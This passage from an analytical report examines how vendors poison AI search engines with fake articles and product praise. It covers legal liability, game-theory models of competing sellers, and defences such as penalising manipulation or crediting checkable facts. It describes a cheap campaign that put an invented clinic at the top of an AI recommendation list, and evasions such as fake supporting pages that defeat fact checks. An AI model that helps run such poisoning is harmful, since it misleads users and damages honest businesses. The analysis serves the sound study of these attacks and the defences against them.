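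The vendor often writes the false claims itself, but can argue that it relied on the client's facts or only supplied software. A Hangzhou court rejected the argument about only supplying software in a related case. The defendants ran an AI tool that wrote product recommendations in the style of a large social media platform. People's Daily Online's *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* reports that the court ordered them to pay the platform 100,000 yuan for unfair competition. One factor the court considered was whether the tool induced people to publish posts that weren't based on real experience. It seems the same reasoning could apply to software such as Liqing, which invented customers for the Apollo-9.

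A hosting site controls its accounts and can see when they post together, but it can't test every product its users review. European law generally protects hosts from liability for illegal content they don't know about, provided they remove it promptly once they do. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act usually prevents courts from treating a site as the publisher of its users' posts. A host can also be the victim, as the platform was in the Hangzhou case.

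An AI company chooses the sources and writes the answer, and it can correct an error for all its users at once. But it may have been deceived itself, and if it were liable for every false statement, it might cite only large, established sites. Shen thinks an AI company could be liable if it tolerates polluted sources, but that it might also sue a vendor for polluting them. Chen Bing and Zhu reject full liability for anything an AI system cites, and they also reject the argument that neutral technology makes the company automatically immune. They would consider how much the company controlled, what it knew and what harm followed. In the United States, it is unsettled whether Section 230 covers text that a company's own model composes from other people's pages.

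### When competing sellers hold back

Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models the competition between sellers as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two sellers offer interchangeable products and share a market worth 1 in each period. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one seller's attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both attacks succeed, the sellers split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its value because users trust the answers less.

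A seller's average payoffs are:

- both refrain: R = 1/2
- it attacks alone: T = 1/2 + p/2 − c
- only its rival attacks: S = 1/2 − p/2
- both attack: Q = 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c

For example, suppose the market is worth 100,000 yuan a month, an attack costs 10,000 and succeeds half the time, and β is 0.4. The table gives one seller's monthly payoff in yuan:

| | Rival refrains | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
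| Seller refrains | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Seller attacks | 65,000 | 32,500 |

Attacking pays more whatever the rival does, but if both attack, each gets 32,500 instead of 50,000. In a single month, both will therefore attack. Over many months, each can threaten to attack forever once the other does. Hu shows that this threat works if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − Q)

where δ is the value of next month's profit relative to this month's. Here the threshold is 15,000 / 32,500, or about 0.46. If the attack cost only 1,000 yuan, the threshold would be 0.74.

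Most businesses value next month's profit at far more than 74% of this month's, so the model predicts that they would refrain from attacking. But the GEO trade is thriving, which suggests that one of the model's other assumptions is wrong. The most doubtful assumption is that each seller can see whether the other attacked. Hu calls this a best case for cooperation, since real sellers see only rankings and citations. The example also assumes that each seller starts with half the market. A new brand that AI systems never mention has little to lose from retaliation, which fits Wang Dingtao's account of who buys GEO. When sellers differ in attack costs or success rates, Hu finds that cooperation depends on the seller with the cheaper or more effective attack.

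Attacks can be very cheap. Sing Tao Headline's *AI植入广告︱百元可上生成式引擎推荐榜 虚假机构排名越名牌* (2026; roughly, "100 yuan buys a place on AI recommendation lists") describes a test by reporters at The Paper, a Shanghai news site. They paid a vendor 100 yuan to promote an invented cosmetic clinic, and half a day later it topped an AI system's list of reliable clinics in a district of Wuxi.

In the same example, a fine would deter a seller that cares only about this month if it raised the expected cost of attacking to 25,000 yuan. The campaign already costs 10,000 yuan, so the expected fine would have to be 15,000. If each fine were 50,000 yuan, regulators would need to catch the seller in 30% of the months in which it attacked. So far, the Beijing and Shenzhen fines were imposed on vendors, not on the clients whose incentives this model describes.

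Hu finds that a partly successful filter can make attacks more attractive. In one example, a seller has a δ of 0.6, perhaps because it may soon leave the market, and an attack costs 1,000 yuan a month. Starting a permanent conflict earns the seller about 6,000 yuan more than refraining if attacks succeed 90% of the time, and about 11,000 more if they succeed 50% of the time. The gain is larger at 50% because weaker attacks do less damage to the market when the rival retaliates. It disappears only when the success rate falls to about 5%. The result applies to impatient sellers who foresee retaliation. In the same example, a seller with a δ of 0.9 wouldn't attack at any success rate.

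### Rewarding facts as well as penalising tricks

Hu leaves the search service outside the game. Xu and colleagues include it as a player that responds to each round of rewriting, and they assume that the seller can see the current defence. In their model, a page's chance of citation rises with its quality and falls with α × m, where m measures how manipulative the page looks and α is the strength of the penalty. In simplified notation, the service's best penalty is

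α* = max{0, (B − M × ρ) / K}

B is the benefit of suppressing manipulated pages, M is the harm from suppressing good ones by mistake, and ρ is the correlation between quality and manipulation. K limits how strong the penalty gets. If B is 0.6 and M and K are both 1, the best penalty is 0.4 when ρ is 0.2, but zero when ρ is 0.6 or more. The formula is an approximation for weak penalties, and the paper's argument against relying on penalties alone is based on it.

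Xu and colleagues propose giving credit for checkable facts, which assumes that a service can separate those facts from manipulative wording. In their data, the two were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.1.

The reported 12.1-point advantage is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the scoring method can rate having no defence above having one. The score adds the percentage of a rewritten page's visibility that the defence removes to the percentage the page still gains over its original visibility. For shopping questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the published figures imply that rewriting raised visibility from 100 to about 119 and the defence lowered it to 102, for a score of 14.4 + 2.2 = 16.6. Without the defence, the same pages would have scored 0 + 19 = 19. A language model that separately rated answer quality also favoured the defence, but only by 0.520 to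 0.515 over removing suspicious pages.

In another of their tests, which is more relevant to content stuffing, the seller created an extra web page that supported its invented claims. When the service checked facts against that page, it missed many of the false claims, so the method relies on a page's earlier version instead. A campaign of many agreeing articles would create many such supporting pages, so a service that extended the reward to new articles would need to check them against sources the seller can't write.

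### Disposable sites and framed rivals

A demotion can be expensive for a manufacturer whose customers find it through Google, but the owner of a site registered last week to host ten articles loses almost nothing. Google's policy treats setting up new sites to keep breaking the rules as a further violation, but Google first has to connect the new site with the old one. A vendor caught posting on a large platform loses an account, while the platform stays in the results. Google also generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its site, so the next post on that platform starts with an advantage.

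A fine can still penalize an owner who moves to another site, if a regulator can find the owner. Baifu had a registered company and an office to inspect. A vendor that works through borrowed accounts or from another country is harder to reach. Chen Bing and Zhu point out that even a successful fine doesn't remove reposts or stored copies of a false claim.

When platforms penalize the sites that carry fake praise rather than the brand it promotes, a rival can do less harm by planting fake praise to frame an honest brand. The brand is more exposed if other people can post on its own site. Google treats spam in comments and forums as a violation, though it acknowledges that site owners are often unaware of it, so a rival could post spam there and report it.

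A leading vendor that described its work as compliant told Chen Guici that it could bury criticism such as "slow service" under positive articles. It said it could also get posts deleted by filing complaints, with the brand's authorisation. If platforms act on complaints without checking them, a seller can get honest criticism deleted the same way.

Police may also investigate attacks on a rival's reputation. *AI投毒产业链揭秘* (2026; roughly, "Inside the AI-poisoning industry"), a self-published article on the portal Sina, says that Shanghai police have solved China's first case of using AI to smear a carmaker. The article is a weak source and gives no details of the evidence.

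If regulators treat benefit as proof of legal responsibility, a rival could frame a seller by paying for fake praise of its products. The seller would benefit from the praise and couldn't easily prove that it hadn't ordered it. Chen Bing and Zhu want sellers and vendors to keep records of what they published, where and when, and platforms to keep records of where content came from. Payment records would also help because they could link the fake articles to the rival.
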